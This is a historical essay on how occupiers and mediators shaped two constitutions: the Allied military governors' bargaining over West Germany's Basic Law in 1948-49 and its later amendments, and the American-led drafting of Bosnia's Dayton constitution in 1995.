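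Most of the council thought this would not work. The war had damaged some regions much more than others, and refugees from the east had crowded into farming states such as Schleswig-Holstein, where they made up about a third of the population. If every state lived on the taxes it could collect, Schleswig-Holstein would have had to house and feed the refugees from one of the weakest tax bases in the country. The majority wanted equalization, which would move money from richer states to poorer ones. The Social Democrats and Free Democrats also wanted a single federal tax service.

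In early February 1949 a five-member cross-party committee reached a compromise. Its expert was Hermann Höpker-Aschoff, a Free Democrat who had been Prussia's finance minister. The Social Democrats accepted the Bundesrat, and in return the federation got its own tax service for federal taxes, wider taxing powers and a role in equalization. To protect the states, the compromise required the Bundesrat's consent for tax laws that affected them. Carlo Schmid, who led the Social Democrats in the council, told the British that his party had given way on everything else and could not face its voters if it lost this too.

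The French and the Americans thought the Bundesrat was poor protection because its members would vote with their parties. Robertson answered that each state's delegates had to vote as a bloc, on their own government's instructions. Both sides were partly right. In 1997 states led by the Social Democrats voted with their party in the Bundesrat, but they still blocked the federal government by stopping Chancellor Helmut Kohl's tax reform.

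### How far federal law could reach

The other dispute was about concurrent powers, which cover subjects on which a state may legislate until the federation does. *Amendments to the Basic Law Proposed by the Three Military Governors*, from March 1949, let the federation act only where "it is clearly impossible for a single Land [state] to enact legislation" or where one state's law would harm another. The council wanted the federation to be free to act whenever necessary to keep the country's law or economy uniform.

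The wording mattered most for nationalization. On March 21, Christopher Mayhew, a British minister, confirmed to the House of Commons that the same limits would apply to federal laws on the ownership of industry (Hansard, 1949). Most of the Ruhr's coal lay in one state, North Rhine-Westphalia, so a federal government that wanted to nationalize the mines would have had trouble showing that no single state could do it. In August 1948 that state's parliament had voted to nationalize coal, but the British, partly under American pressure, withheld their approval on the ground that the matter should wait for a future German government. If the March text had then kept that government from acting, neither it nor the state could have nationalized the mines.

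### What each ally wanted

France had fought Germany three times in 70 years and wanted a weak central government there for its own safety. Koenig also insisted on keeping Berlin out of the new state, because the French government feared the city would again become the natural capital.

Clay believed in states' rights, and Birke reports that he also felt obliged to oppose socialization in any form. The Social Democrats would need a strong federal government to carry out socialization. Clay's federalism therefore served an economic interest as well as a constitutional belief, and it helped the party he preferred, the Christian Democrats. In April he complained that Washington was about to repudiate them after they had "loyally stood by".

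The British preferred centralized finance, as at home, and their Labour government had nationalized Britain's coal industry in 1947. A Foreign Office memorandum in the British Cabinet's *Germany* (1949) describes the French and Americans as backing the Christian Democrats in the tax dispute "and ourselves backing the Social Democrats". Birke thinks it inaccurate to call this one-sided favoritism, because Britain mainly wanted a text that both large parties could support. Robertson's practical argument was that if the Christian Democrats pushed through their own draft, states with Social Democratic majorities could refuse to ratify it. That argument and the party preference supported the same policy, and the British never had to choose between them.

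### From advice to deadlock

The council treated the November memorandum as mere commentary. Its members resolved, with only the Communist dissenting, to continue as representatives of the German people. Chaput de Saintonge, whose office collected information at dinners and cocktail parties, reported in December that most members expected the governors to accept whatever they wrote because the Allies badly needed a West German government.

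Adenauer tried to make use of the Allies. On December 16 and 17 he met the governors in Frankfurt and described the parties' differences over finance and the second chamber. The Social Democrats accused him of inviting the generals to overrule votes that his party had lost in committee. The British liaison officer had a similar suspicion, writing that Adenauer hoped the governors would "extricate his party" from its difficulties. Cuban factions had courted the Americans in much the same way. In Bonn, appeals to the Allies made every compromise less secure, because a party that had conceded something could hope to get it back from them.

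When the governors discussed the February draft, Clay was greatly disappointed. According to Murphy (1949), he thought the Allies could "probably only get what we want by dictating it", and he was prepared to do without a West German government if the text was wrong. Koenig agreed with all his criticisms. Robertson admitted that the draft departed from the Allies' requirements but did not think this serious enough to justify rejecting it. He warned that changing the tax clauses would destroy the bargain between the parties.

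On March 2 the governors gave the Germans a memorandum that rewrote the tax clauses and narrowed federal legislative powers. The memorandum described the changes as suggestions, but the French military government soon made it known that they were final. A new committee of seven made few changes, and on March 19 Robertson told Clay that he would not join in any further pressure on the Germans. Clay replied that he would not act with Koenig alone. A few days later he told Robertson that the German proposals would create a state "more centralised than that under Hitler". On March 25 the French liaison officer called off a meeting with the Germans before it began.

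Bevin took the matter to Washington, where the three foreign ministers met in early April. George Kennan of the State Department had just returned from Germany and recommended accepting the German proposals. The French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, was also willing to concede, because the new Atlantic alliance offered France more security than a weak German tax administration would. On April 5 the ministers publicly urged the Germans to give "due consideration" to the governors' recommendations. On April 8 they agreed on a second message, which promised "sympathetic consideration" for any tax rules that left both the federation and the states financially strong and independent. They were also prepared to let the federation give the states grants for schools, health and welfare. They let the governors decide when to deliver this message, and Clay held it back, hoping that the Social Democrats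 would concede first.

### What the Social Democrats knew

On April 14 Robertson met Schmid and Menzel privately. He reported to London that he had given them "pretty clear hints as to the contents of the message" and urged them to present the ideas as their own. He believed Clay had agreed to this, though Clay may have meant something narrower. He hoped to strengthen the moderates before the party's leaders met in Hanover.

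That meeting, held on April 20, rejected the governors' demands. Kurt Schumacher, the party's leader, had been ill for months. He wanted a confrontation and presented the party as the defender of German interests. The next day the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, asked the army to order Clay to hand over the message, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The message reached Bonn on April 22. *1949. Western Occupation Powers Urge Statehood for West Germany* (Downs, 2017), which reprints a CBS radio script of April 23, calls it a "surprise move". To the public, the Allies seemed to have backed down because Schumacher had stood firm.

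In the election campaign that summer, Adenauer said that the British had tipped off the Social Democrats. Schumacher denied it and called him a liar. Robertson's report proves that Adenauer was right about Schmid and Menzel, and they had every reason to tell their leader before a meeting on this question. So when Schumacher refused to compromise, he almost certainly knew that the Allies were willing to, though he could not be sure how far they would go.

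The tip made the refusal much safer but probably did not cause it. On March 25, two weeks before the ministers changed their position, the party's executive had already told the British that it would make no more concessions. Adenauer's party had meanwhile been moving toward the governors' demands, unaware that the governors' own governments had softened their position.

### The bargain of April 25

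The two parties agreed on a common position and met the governors in Frankfurt on April 25. Robertson helped find the formula on federal law, which let the federation act to preserve "legal or economic unity". He told London that the formula gave the Germans "all they can want" and was meant to reassure the Social Democrats about nationalization. On equalization, Clay wanted the federation to help poor states only from its own revenue, and counted on Koenig's support. He then learned that the French liaison officer had already conceded transfers from the states' taxes, so the governors allowed both methods.

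The Germans also compromised. The new text separated federal and state revenue more clearly and left the states to collect many taxes, including most of the income tax. The press report *Agreement on Form of West German State* quotes Robertson as saying that both large parties had made concessions and that the governors "have also been very co-operative".

Chaput de Saintonge later blamed Clay, arguing that the Basic Law would have been more federal if the Allies had left the February draft alone. He was right that federal grants gave the central government more influence over the states. But he had opposed Clay throughout, and he did not mention that the Social Democrats failed to get the single federal tax service they had wanted.

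### Did three supervisors impose less than one?

Disagreement among the Allies helped the Germans from the start. The instructions of 1948 were vague because the three powers could not agree on anything more exact. Clay could not issue an ultimatum in March 1949 because only two of the three governors were ready to reject the draft. The Social Democrats also had a sympathetic general who told them how much room they had to negotiate.

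The three military governors got their way without much trouble when they agreed. They kept Berlin from becoming a full part of the federation, denied its representatives in parliament a vote, and barred the federal government from using its emergency police powers without Allied permission. If the Allies had been equally united on taxes, the Germans would probably have had to accept most of the March memorandum.

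But having several supervisors does not always protect the drafters. If all three must approve the text, each can hold out for its own demand, and the drafters may have to satisfy the strictest. Koenig was still considering adding reservations after the council's final vote in May, until Bevin asked Schuman to hurry him. In Japan, by contrast, Allied rivalry had only made MacArthur hurry.

The division worked in West Germany's favor because the Allied governments wanted a result quickly and the two main German parties mostly kept to their agreement. The American and French governments overruled their own generals once failure seemed worse than a centralized tax system. Birke's account relies on British files, so it may overstate Britain's part, and Schuman had his own reasons to change course. But Robertson's refusal to join in more pressure is well documented, and it left the next step to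 the foreign ministers.

### Approval, Bavaria and the Occupation Statute

The council adopted the Basic Law on May 8, 1949, by 53 votes to 12. Six of the eight CSU delegates voted against it, as did the Communists and two small parties. The governors approved it on May 12 in a letter to Adenauer that stressed their continuing control over police powers, as German History in Documents and Images (1949) notes. They also reserved their position on Berlin and froze most state boundaries until a peace treaty.

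Ten state parliaments ratified the Basic Law. Bavaria's rejected it on May 20 by 101 votes to 63, mainly because it gave the states too little power. But the Bavarian parliament accepted that the Basic Law would apply in Bavaria if two-thirds of the states approved it. The occupiers had set this two-thirds rule in the Frankfurt Documents, and it prevented any one state from blocking the constitution. Bavaria's complaint was similar to Clay's, so the occupiers' demands had support in Germany, although not from a majority of the drafters.

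The Basic Law first operated under the Occupation Statute, which is reproduced in the British Cabinet's *Germany*. The three occupying governments kept powers over fields including disarmament, the Ruhr, reparations, foreign affairs, foreign trade and the security of their troops. Ordinary German laws took effect after 21 days unless the Allies objected. Amendments to the Basic Law needed the express and unanimous approval of the three governments, while most other Allied decisions needed only a majority. The three governments could also take back full authority if they thought this essential for security or for preserving democratic government. The Platt Amendment had given the United States the same kind of open-ended power over Cuba.

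The Allies set out their reserved powers in the Occupation Statute, which was separate from the constitution, unlike Cuba's appendix, and promised to review it within 18 months. They could therefore give up their powers without anyone having to amend the Basic Law. They loosened the statute in 1951 and ended it on May 5, 1955, when West Germany was about to join NATO. By then they wanted German soldiers, and Adenauer had made greater independence one of his conditions for providing them. The Allies kept their rights over Berlin and Germany as a whole, and until 1968 they also kept some emergency rights to protect their troops.

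### What the Germans kept and what they changed

The safeguards that Germans designed to prevent a repeat of the Weimar Republic, the democracy that ended with Hitler, have lasted. Under Weimar's constitution, parliament could bring down a government without agreeing on another. In September 1932 Nazis and Communists helped pass a vote of no confidence in Franz von Papen's cabinet by 512 to 42, though they would never have governed together. Under Article 67 of the Basic Law, parliament can remove a chancellor through a vote of no confidence only by electing a successor, a procedure called a constructive vote of no confidence. Parliament has removed a chancellor this way once, in 1982, when it replaced Helmut Schmidt with Helmut Kohl.

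British officials complained in their commentary on the February draft that the rules for appointing and dismissing the chancellor recalled the system under Bismarck, when ministers did not answer to parliament. They let the rules pass as a German solution to a German problem. The clause that made chancellors hard to remove suited Adenauer, who won the office by a single vote, but the experts at Herrenchiemsee had proposed it more than a year earlier, when nobody knew who would be chancellor.

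The drafters also put some principles beyond amendment. Hitler's Enabling Act of 1933 had passed with the two-thirds majority that Weimar's constitution required for amendments, after the Nazis had arrested or driven out the Communist deputies. Article 79 therefore forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy, the protection of human dignity or the division of the country into states with a share in lawmaking. The Germans wrote this clause themselves, and it protects the federal system that the Allies had asked for. MacArthur had removed a similar clause from the draft of Japan's constitution.

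The drafters had left the final division of tax revenue for later, and parliament amended the Basic Law to settle it in December 1955, seven months after the Occupation Statute ended. The amendment made the federation and the states share income and corporation tax, with about a third going to the federation, and made equalization between rich and poor states compulsory. A deadline in the Basic Law, postponed twice, explains the timing, but the Allies had demanded separate federal and state taxes, and the new rules did the opposite. Bavaria, which had rejected the Basic Law for giving the states too little, received more from equalization than it paid in nearly every year until the late 1980s.

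The larger change came on May 12, 1969, twenty years to the day after the governors' approval. The Christian Democrats and Social Democrats were governing together and had the two-thirds majorities they needed. They added turnover tax, the main tax on sales, to the shared taxes. They also created "joint tasks", such as building universities, in which the federation helps plan and pay for work that belongs to the states. The Letter of Advice was meant to prevent such arrangements by limiting federal spending to federal responsibilities.

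Under a part of the Allied plan that survived, state tax offices still collect income tax, including the federation's share. Federal finance ministers have since proposed a single national tax service, but the states have refused. The states found their own use for collecting the tax, and they can defend the arrangement in the Bundesrat.

The limit on federal legislation was weak for decades because the Constitutional Court let parliament judge when a uniform law was needed. In 1994, 45 years after the governors' memorandum, German politicians adopted a limit rather like the one Clay had asked for. The amendment tightened the test and allowed the states to enforce it in court, and the judges began to apply it strictly in 2002.

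### The choice of 1990

Article 146 stated that the Basic Law would expire when the German people freely adopted a constitution. The premiers of 1948 had meant this to happen at reunification. But when East Germany's communist government collapsed, the country could also unite under Article 23, which allowed other parts of Germany to join the federation and accept its constitution.

Many Social Democrats and East German civil rights campaigners wanted a new constitution and a referendum. Kohl's government preferred that East Germany join under Article 23, which was quicker. Speed mattered because East Germans were moving west in large numbers and Moscow was still willing to agree. Article 23 also let his party avoid an assembly that might have added rights to work and housing. In the free election of March 1990, the parties allied with Kohl won 48 percent of the East German vote after promising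 rapid union. On August 23 East Germany's parliament voted by 294 to 62 to join, and the two countries united on October 3.

Kohl had a political interest in keeping the existing text, so the decision was not a neutral judgment of its quality. Still, no occupier insisted on it, and Article 146 allowed Germans to lawfully replace even the clauses that Article 79 protects from amendment. East German voters had endorsed parties that wanted to join under the Basic Law, while West German voters had no comparable chance to endorse it in 1949. Parliament kept a revised Article 146, so Germans can still replace the Basic Law with a constitution of their own choosing, though they have instead amended it more than 60 times.

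## Bosnia in 1995: a constitution negotiated at an American air base

Foreign mediators wrote the constitution of Bosnia and Herzegovina, but it needed the consent of leaders whose armies had been fighting each other for three and a half years. It is Annex 4 of the peace agreement that the presidents of Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia reached on November 21, 1995, after three weeks of talks at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base outside Dayton, Ohio. No foreign army controlled Bosnia at the time, although a NATO force of 60,000 began to arrive a month later.

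*The Dayton Constitution of Bosnia and Herzegovina*, by James O'Brien, is the most detailed account of how the text came about. O'Brien was a lawyer on the American team, so he had a stake in the constitution's reputation, but he is candid about its faults. Members of the other delegations have published their own accounts.

### Keeping the old plan

Bosnia had been one of the six republics of Yugoslavia. In the 1991 census about 44 percent of its people were Muslims (now usually called Bosniacs), 31 percent were Serbs and 17 percent were Croats. Bosniacs and Croats voted for independence in early 1992. The Serbs boycotted the referendum, and their leaders declared a state of their own, Republika Srpska. Croat nationalists set up another, Herceg-Bosna. President Slobodan Milošević of Serbia backed the Serbs, and President Franjo Tuđman of Croatia backed the Croats. The war killed about 100,000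 people. In 1994 American mediators persuaded the Bosniacs and Croats to stop fighting each other and form the Federation.

That summer the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Russia, known as the Contact Group, proposed to keep Bosnia as one country, with 51 percent of the land for the Federation and 49 percent for the Serbs. The Serbs held about 70 percent and refused. By September 1995 they were losing territory fast to a Croat and Bosniac offensive while NATO bombed them, and the Americans could have asked for different terms.

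In the State Department's *Richard Holbrooke, Roberts Owen Interview* (1996), O'Brien asked whether the Americans had thought of proposing a strong central government, or a Serb unit with very few powers. Richard Holbrooke, who had led the negotiations, replied that senior officials in Washington had chosen to keep the Contact Group plan, and that this was probably the most important strategic decision anyone made. He had wanted to stop the offensive because the capture of Banja Luka, the main Serb-held city, would have created another 200,000 refugees, and because the Croats and Bosniacs had already started shooting at each other over captured towns.

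Holbrooke also recalled that Warren Christopher, the secretary of state, had negotiated the Contact Group plan himself and did not want to reopen it. Roberts Owen, the team's senior lawyer, also remembered that top officials were committed to the plan, but said he was not sure why. O'Brien pointed out that the plan divided the land without settling what powers the Serb unit would have. The Americans could therefore have kept the map and still offered the Serbs less self-government. Muhamed Šaćirbey, the Bosnian foreign minister, had suggested a Serb unit with no foreign relations of its own, and Owen remembered him raising the idea several times. But Owen had not seen it as his job to put such options to Holbrooke.

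### Two sets of principles

Owen wrote the first principles in longhand on an airplane, without looking at other peace agreements. He wanted a few simple statements that all sides could accept before they saw anything complicated. Bosnia would keep its borders and consist of two Entities, the Federation and a Serb one. Each Entity could form "parallel special relationships" with neighboring countries.

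Milošević fought hardest for the right to form "special parallel relationships" with neighboring states, which the Americans thought could lead to the Bosnian Serbs gradually joining Serbia. They asked him to accept that the phrase did not permit secession. He refused, saying that he would never do anything so dishonorable as encourage secession and that he would be insulting himself by promising not to. Šaćirbey then insisted on adding that any such relationship must be consistent with Bosnia's sovereignty and territorial integrity. The final constitution includes both phrases in the same clause and leaves a court to work out what they mean together.

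President Alija Izetbegović of Bosnia objected less to a Serb Entity than to calling it Republika Srpska. He gave way after midnight in the American ambassador's living room in Ankara. In *Bosnia to War, to Dayton, and to Its Slow Peace* (2021), Carl Bildt thinks the NATO airstrikes probably helped persuade him. In his view, Izetbegović had begged for the airstrikes and could hardly refuse a political step once he had them. Holbrooke later wondered whether giving the Serbs the name had been a mistake. The three foreign ministers adopted the principles in Geneva on September 8.

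The second set, which they adopted in New York on September 26, dealt with institutions. Tihomir Loza describes the American bargaining over it in *A New Bosnia Drafting Peace*. On September 23 Radovan Karadžić, the political leader of the Bosnian Serbs, rejected a joint presidency and direct elections to a national parliament. The Americans appealed to Milošević, and by the next morning Karadžić's group had accepted most of the proposals, though the Americans had also made concessions.

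The Bosniac leaders disagreed among themselves. Prime Minister Haris Silajdžić wanted executive power to lie with a cabinet, in which he may have seen himself serving. He objected to a strong presidency, to which voters were almost certain to elect Izetbegović. Elster would have expected personal interests to shape such a dispute. On the last morning of the talks, Izetbegović agreed to drop the word "direct" from the promise of elections because Milošević objected to it.

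When the Dayton talks began, the two Entities and the Serb name were no longer open to negotiation, because the mediators had promised to respect the principles. The details were less settled, and in an oral history recorded by the association ADST, an American diplomat recalls only "a rough outline of the division of powers" before Dayton.

### Who was in the room

Holbrooke and Bildt, a former Swedish prime minister who represented the European Union and the United Nations, co-chaired the talks. The Americans controlled the drafting and decided when each side saw a proposal.

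Milošević spoke for the Bosnian Serbs under an agreement that the head of the Serbian Orthodox Church had arbitrated at the end of August. Karadžić and the Serb general Ratko Mladić stayed away because an international tribunal had indicted them for war crimes and Holbrooke had said he would not negotiate with them. Milošević wanted an end to economic sanctions on his country and, according to O'Brien, had little interest in how Bosnia was governed. Tuđman's government in Zagreb represented the Bosnian Croats. Some Bosnian Serbs and Croats were at the base and joined a few sessions, but they had to leave whenever their patrons wanted them out.

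Neither the Bosnian Serbs nor the Bosnian Croats liked the result. Ivan Simonovic, who was legal adviser to the Croatian delegation, recounts in *Could and Should Have We Done Better in Dayton?* (2005) that Momčilo Krajišnik refused to initial the agreement for the Bosnian Serbs, so Milošević did it for him. Krešimir Zubak, the Croat president of the Federation, also refused, and another Croat official initialed it instead. An American diplomat recalls in *The Foreign Service Journal* (2025) that many Serbs in the delegation were devastated and saw the agreement as a sellout.

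The delegations negotiated under a news blackout, which O'Brien thinks would have been impossible a few years later, once everyone had cell phones. They made most of their offers to the mediators rather than to each other, and could not tell whether the mediators had passed them on. This reduced posturing and also meant nobody in Bosnia could object to a clause before it was final. Šaćirbey, who was good on television, lost influence at Dayton because, as a diplomat told The Independent, "he'd been denied the megaphone".

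The British Academy's *Case Study / Bosnia-Herzegovina*, by Laura Wise, notes that the peace process mostly excluded women, displaced people and anyone outside the three main groups, including Roma and Jews. Wise counted 113 peace agreements concerning Bosnia and found only one that a woman had signed on behalf of a party to the conflict. She was Biljana Plavšić, a Bosnian Serb nationalist, so her signature did little to widen the range of interests represented.

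### From two drafts to one

The Americans wrote a first outline of a peace agreement in late August. They borrowed from the Federation's founding agreement and from a failed plan that mediators had negotiated in 1993 aboard a British aircraft carrier, HMS Invincible. They largely ignored the outline for several weeks while they worked on a ceasefire, and in early October they produced a fuller draft with the core of a constitution. European lawyers had been writing their own proposals, which they brought to Washington in the last week of October. The two teams merged the drafts, mostly over the weekend before the talks opened on November 1.

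The Europeans cared most about the executive. They wanted a prime minister and a cabinet with real independence, because they thought a country hoping to join the European Union should have a modern European government. The Bosnian, Serbian and Croatian negotiators had grown up with Yugoslavia's eight-member presidency and assumed Bosnia would have a collective one too. The Serbs would not accept any central body with the word "government" in its name. The constitution therefore created a Council of Ministers with a "chair", under a three-member presidency.

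The constitution got little attention until the final week because the mediators spent much of their time on the military annexes and a territorial dispute between Croatia and Serbia. Bildt admits that constitutional questions deserved more attention but doubts that anything radically different was possible.

### What the wartime parties demanded

Simonovic attributes each group's demands to its size. The Bosniacs, the largest group, favored majority rule and a strong central government because they expected to hold the majority in it. The Serbs already had Republika Srpska and wanted the central government to stay out of its affairs. The Croats, the smallest group, wanted an Entity of their own, but the foreign powers refused because they feared it would break up the country. The Croats then insisted on equal numbers of seats and on decisions by consensus. This refusal therefore helped produce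 the ethnic parity that many foreign officials later complained about.

The Bosniacs won the opening article, under which Bosnia "shall continue its legal existence" as a state within its existing borders and no part has the right to leave. But most of the institutional rules that follow protect the leaders of one group from the voters or leaders of another.

Voters in the Federation elect a Bosniac and a Croat to the three-member presidency, and voters in Republika Srpska elect a Serb. A Serb who lives in the Federation cannot stand for the presidency, and neither can a Bosniac or Croat who lives in Republika Srpska. The constitution names Bosniacs, Croats and Serbs as "constituent peoples" and calls everyone else "Others". A Jewish or Roma citizen who does not claim to belong to one of the three peoples cannot stand for the presidency in either territory.

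O'Brien thinks the rule was meant to protect the dominant parties. Representatives of all three delegations discussed the election rules together, in one of the few sessions where the Bosnian Serbs negotiated for themselves. They had been at war with each other but shared an interest in shutting out moderate rivals within their own groups. The Croat leaders, for instance, preferred to leave out Croats from Republika Srpska because they worried that these voters would be less nationalistic than those in Herceg-Bosna.

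The three members of the Presidency are supposed to agree. If they can't, two can outvote the third, who then has three days to declare the decision "destructive of a vital interest" of his Entity. A Serb member's objection goes to the parliament of Republika Srpska, and a Bosniac's or Croat's goes to the delegates of his own people in the Federation's upper house. If two-thirds of those legislators support him within ten days, the decision does not take effect.

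According to O'Brien, the parties also insisted in the last days at Dayton on a second chamber of parliament, the House of Peoples. It has five Bosniacs, five Croats and five Serbs. The parliament of Republika Srpska chooses the Serbs, and the Bosniac and Croat delegates in the Federation's upper house choose the rest, so voters don't elect any of them directly. Japanese ministers had also asked for a second chamber in 1946, but the Americans insisted that it be elected.

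Every law must pass both chambers, and OHR's *Constitution of Bosnia and Herzegovina*, which gives the full text of Annex 4, contains three separate ways for a minority to stop it:

1. At least three delegates from each people must be present in the House of Peoples. If three of the five Croats stay at home, the chamber can't meet.
2. A law fails if two-thirds of the members from either Entity vote against it. Republika Srpska has 14 of the 42 seats in the lower house, the House of Representatives, so ten of its members can defeat a law that the other 32 support.
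3. Three of a people's five delegates in the House of Peoples can declare that a proposal would destroy a vital interest of that people. It then needs a majority of the Bosniacs, of the Croats and of the Serbs who vote.

The second veto mainly helps the Serbs. Croats and Bosniacs share the Federation's 28 seats in the lower house. Blocking a law takes 19 of those 28 votes, and Croats alone were unlikely to have that many. The third veto gives Croats the protection they lack in the lower house. The constitution does not define a vital interest. If another people disputes the claim and a committee can't settle it, the Constitutional Court reviews it for "procedural regularity".

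The constitution left the central parliament little to legislate about. It lists ten responsibilities for the central government, including foreign policy, customs policy and air traffic control. All powers it does not expressly give to the center belong to the two Entities, so they kept the police, the schools and most courts. The Entities fund the central budget, two-thirds from the Federation and one-third from Republika Srpska, except where the central parliament raises its own revenue. Fred Morrison wrote in *The Constitution of Bosnia-Herzegovina* (1996) that the constitution made the Articles of Confederation, the weak American union of the 1780s, look centralized. Each member of the presidency has command authority over armed forces, which Morrison took as an admission that the country had at least three armies.

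Foreign mediators had been proposing ethnic arrangements since before the fighting started, so the wartime leaders do not bear all the blame. A European plan of March 1992 divided Bosnia into three units "based on national principles", as Wise notes. The Vance-Owen plan of 1993, named after its American and British mediators, had a nine-member presidency with three seats for each people, and vetoes on matters of vital concern. It described these as interim measures on the way to a more ordinary democracy. Williams and Ramelli (2026), in *Crafting Peace Under Duress*, trace the vetoes further back, to an "inherently undemocratic Yugoslav template". The parties at Dayton were asking for things they had come to expect from both Yugoslav law and foreign diplomats.

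### What the mediators refused and what they added

As a further guarantee, the dominant parties wanted a caucus of the largest party in each ethnic group to choose that group's member of the presidency. The nationalist parties were the largest, so they would have controlled all three seats without having to win a popular vote for them. The mediators refused because the agreement was presented as establishing a democracy. O'Brien adds that the parties made their most extreme proposals when their own foreign advisers were out of the room, so they probably knew how these would look. Voters elect the members of the presidency and the lower house directly, even though Karadžić had rejected direct elections for parliament in September and Izetbegović had let the word "direct" be dropped.

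The parties readily accepted human rights clauses, and the lawyers could hardly write them fast enough. Article II makes the European Convention on Human Rights apply directly in Bosnia, with "priority over all other law". It also gives refugees the right to return home and recover their property. Article X forbids any amendment that would "eliminate or diminish" these rights. West Germany's local drafters had chosen a similar limit themselves. At Dayton, by contrast, O'Brien recalls that hardly anyone noticed the sentences on European law.

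A government gives up little by agreeing to a list of rights that nobody can enforce, so the parties' quick agreement is weak evidence of their intentions. They resisted any institution that could make the Entities obey, but the mediators obtained a Constitutional Court that can strike down an Entity's laws and hear appeals from its courts. The Federation chooses four of the nine judges and Republika Srpska two. The president of the European Court of Human Rights chooses the other three, who may not be citizens of Bosnia or a neighboring state. If each people has two of the six local judges, as Morrison expected, the three foreigners can form a majority with the judges of any one people.

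O'Brien attributes this success to the arrangement under which Milošević spoke for the Bosnian Serbs. Because he wanted the peace, they could not argue that all of it should fail for the sake of their Entity's supremacy. The Croatian government did not care enough about the point to fight for the Bosnian Croats. Milošević, like the foreign lawyers, would not live under the constitution he was approving, and his indifference to Bosnian Serb concerns helped individual citizens get a court.

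The mediators added other clauses that took decisions away from local leaders. For the first six years, the International Monetary Fund would appoint a foreign governor of the central bank, and the bank could not create money to lend. Anyone who defied an order to appear before the war crimes tribunal could not hold public office. Owen remembered Milošević accepting that principle fairly easily, although O'Brien recalled that Milošević had earlier argued for letting Karadžić run so that he could lose.

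The constitution also left room for a stronger central government. That government could take on whatever responsibilities it needed to protect Bosnia's sovereignty, borders, independence and legal standing among other states, and the Entities could agree to give it further powers without an amendment. Bildt says the constitution set a minimum for central power but no maximum. The text places few explicit limits on the powers of the Council of Ministers, partly because it says so little about the Council.

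Article II promises political rights without discrimination by religion or national origin, but Article V bars some citizens from the presidency because of their ethnicity. The refugee clause makes this conflict worse. As Wise points out, a Bosniac who uses his constitutional right to return home to a town in Republika Srpska loses his right to stand for the presidency there.

### In force on signature

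The constitution took effect when the presidents signed the peace agreement in Paris on December 14, 1995. It required no vote by any legislature or by the people. It ends with three short declarations of approval, one for the Republic and one for each Entity.

The lawyers proposed that the constitution take effect without first being approved at home, and the Contact Group agreed without much argument, because leaders had used votes at home to escape earlier deals. In 1993 the Bosnian Serb leadership signed the Vance-Owen plan on condition that its assembly approved, and the assembly rejected it. In 1995 the mediators encouraged the delegations to seek approval at home but warned them not to come back without it. Both Entity legislatures approved the text after it was already in force.

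The arrangement removes the second of Rousseau's safeguards, the free vote of the people, which the occupiers of Haiti had at least pretended to provide. The mediators' reason is hard to dismiss, since a referendum in late 1995 would have given every nationalist party another chance to stop the peace. But that reason doesn't explain why the agreement never provided for a later vote, once people had gone home and could campaign safely.

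The mediators hoped that elections within nine months would make up for the lack of a vote on the constitution. Voters could choose who held the offices but not whether the offices should exist. *A Constitution of the People and How to Achieve It* calls the drafting "extremely elite led", which is, if anything, an understatement.

### What the mediators wanted

Annex 4 gives no foreign power anything as valuable as the naval base the United States took in Cuba or the land American officials hoped to buy in Haiti. The mediators' interests mainly affected how fast they worked and which disputes they avoided.

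American officials wanted above all to end the war quickly, partly out of compassion after Serb forces murdered some 8,000 Bosniac men and boys at Srebrenica in July. But the United States had also promised to send troops to help rescue the UN peacekeepers if they had to leave under fire. In AFSA's *The Dayton Peace Accords at 30*, a diplomat describes how this commitment made officials see how badly things could go for Washington. Bildt writes that they viewed the prospect of such a rescue "with sheer horror". A peace agreement would let American soldiers arrive as peacekeepers rather than in the middle of a battle.

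The war had also divided the United States from its European allies for three years. O'Brien describes mediators who were "weary of the strains" and eager to get Bosnia off the front pages. Simonovic adds motives even less related to Bosnia, saying that American officials were thinking about the next presidential election and NATO's expansion into Eastern Europe, and that Russia wanted to show it still mattered. Simonovic, a Croatian lawyer, worked for a government with many interests of its own, but he and O'Brien, an American lawyer, agree that the foreign powers were not thinking only of Bosnians.

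The Clinton administration promised that its troops would stay for only a year, until just after the election of November 1996. According to O'Brien, this limit is one reason the mediators wrote a full constitution at Dayton instead of the interim arrangement they had discussed. They expected to lose most of their influence when the soldiers left, so they tried to settle everything before then. The early elections also suited a short mission, and they favored the parties that already had money, newspapers and armed supporters.

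The deadline was wrong, since foreign troops were still in Bosnia decades later. If the mediators had expected the troops to stay that long, they could have agreed on temporary rules and waited for other politicians to emerge. Paul Williams was a legal adviser to the Bosnian delegation. In *Negotiating Peace Under Fire*, Williams and Beta (2025) call the result "more a ceasefire mechanism than a blueprint for governance".

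### Rights for citizens, offices for leaders

O'Brien argues that the mediators may have given Bosnia a more democratic constitution than Bosnians could have written at the end of the war. He also writes that the agreement "bought off wartime leaders, and the constitution was the price tag". Both claims can be true, but the evidence for them differs in quality.

The refusal of the party caucuses is the best evidence for O'Brien's first claim, because it shows what the parties would have written if left alone. The Constitutional Court is also good evidence, though he may exaggerate the change. He contrasts it with the September principles, which he says had no judiciary and left the Entities to settle disputes by arbitration, mainly because the Serbs insisted. But Owen recalled in 1996 that the Americans had insisted on arbitration and that Milošević had opposed it. Loza reports that the Americans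 were already trying to introduce a constitutional court in September. So the court was probably an early American aim, and its power over the Entities was the later gain.

The claim is weaker when O'Brien speaks of what "Bosnians" could have produced, since he is comparing the mediators with the leaders of three nationalist movements. The mediators had to invite these leaders because they commanded the armies. The comparison shows that the outsiders did better for citizens than the local politicians who were available, but it doesn't show what the many people left out of the talks would have wanted.

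The constitution supports the charge that the mediators won those leaders' agreement by giving them offices. Several of the clauses that limited local leaders had time limits. The foreign central bank governor would serve six years, and after five years parliament could change how the three foreign judges were chosen. The ethnic seats and vetoes have no time limit, although the Vance-Owen plan had treated similar ones as temporary. Amending them requires a two-thirds vote in the lower house, and each people's delegates can use their veto in the House of Peoples, so the leaders who benefited from these rules would have to consent to losing them.

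Bosnia also had a great many offices, with 14 governments and 180 ministers by 2005, according to Simonovic. The Federation's ten cantons, each with its own government, predate Dayton and come from the agreement of 1994. The mediators at Dayton kept that structure and added another government above it.

Every group with an army had to prefer the constitution to fighting, so it guaranteed each a share of power that the group could not lose in an election. Bildt defends the ethnic structure on similar grounds and invites its critics to try persuading the Scots to accept total integration with England. The leaders might well have refused to sign without guaranteed shares of power.

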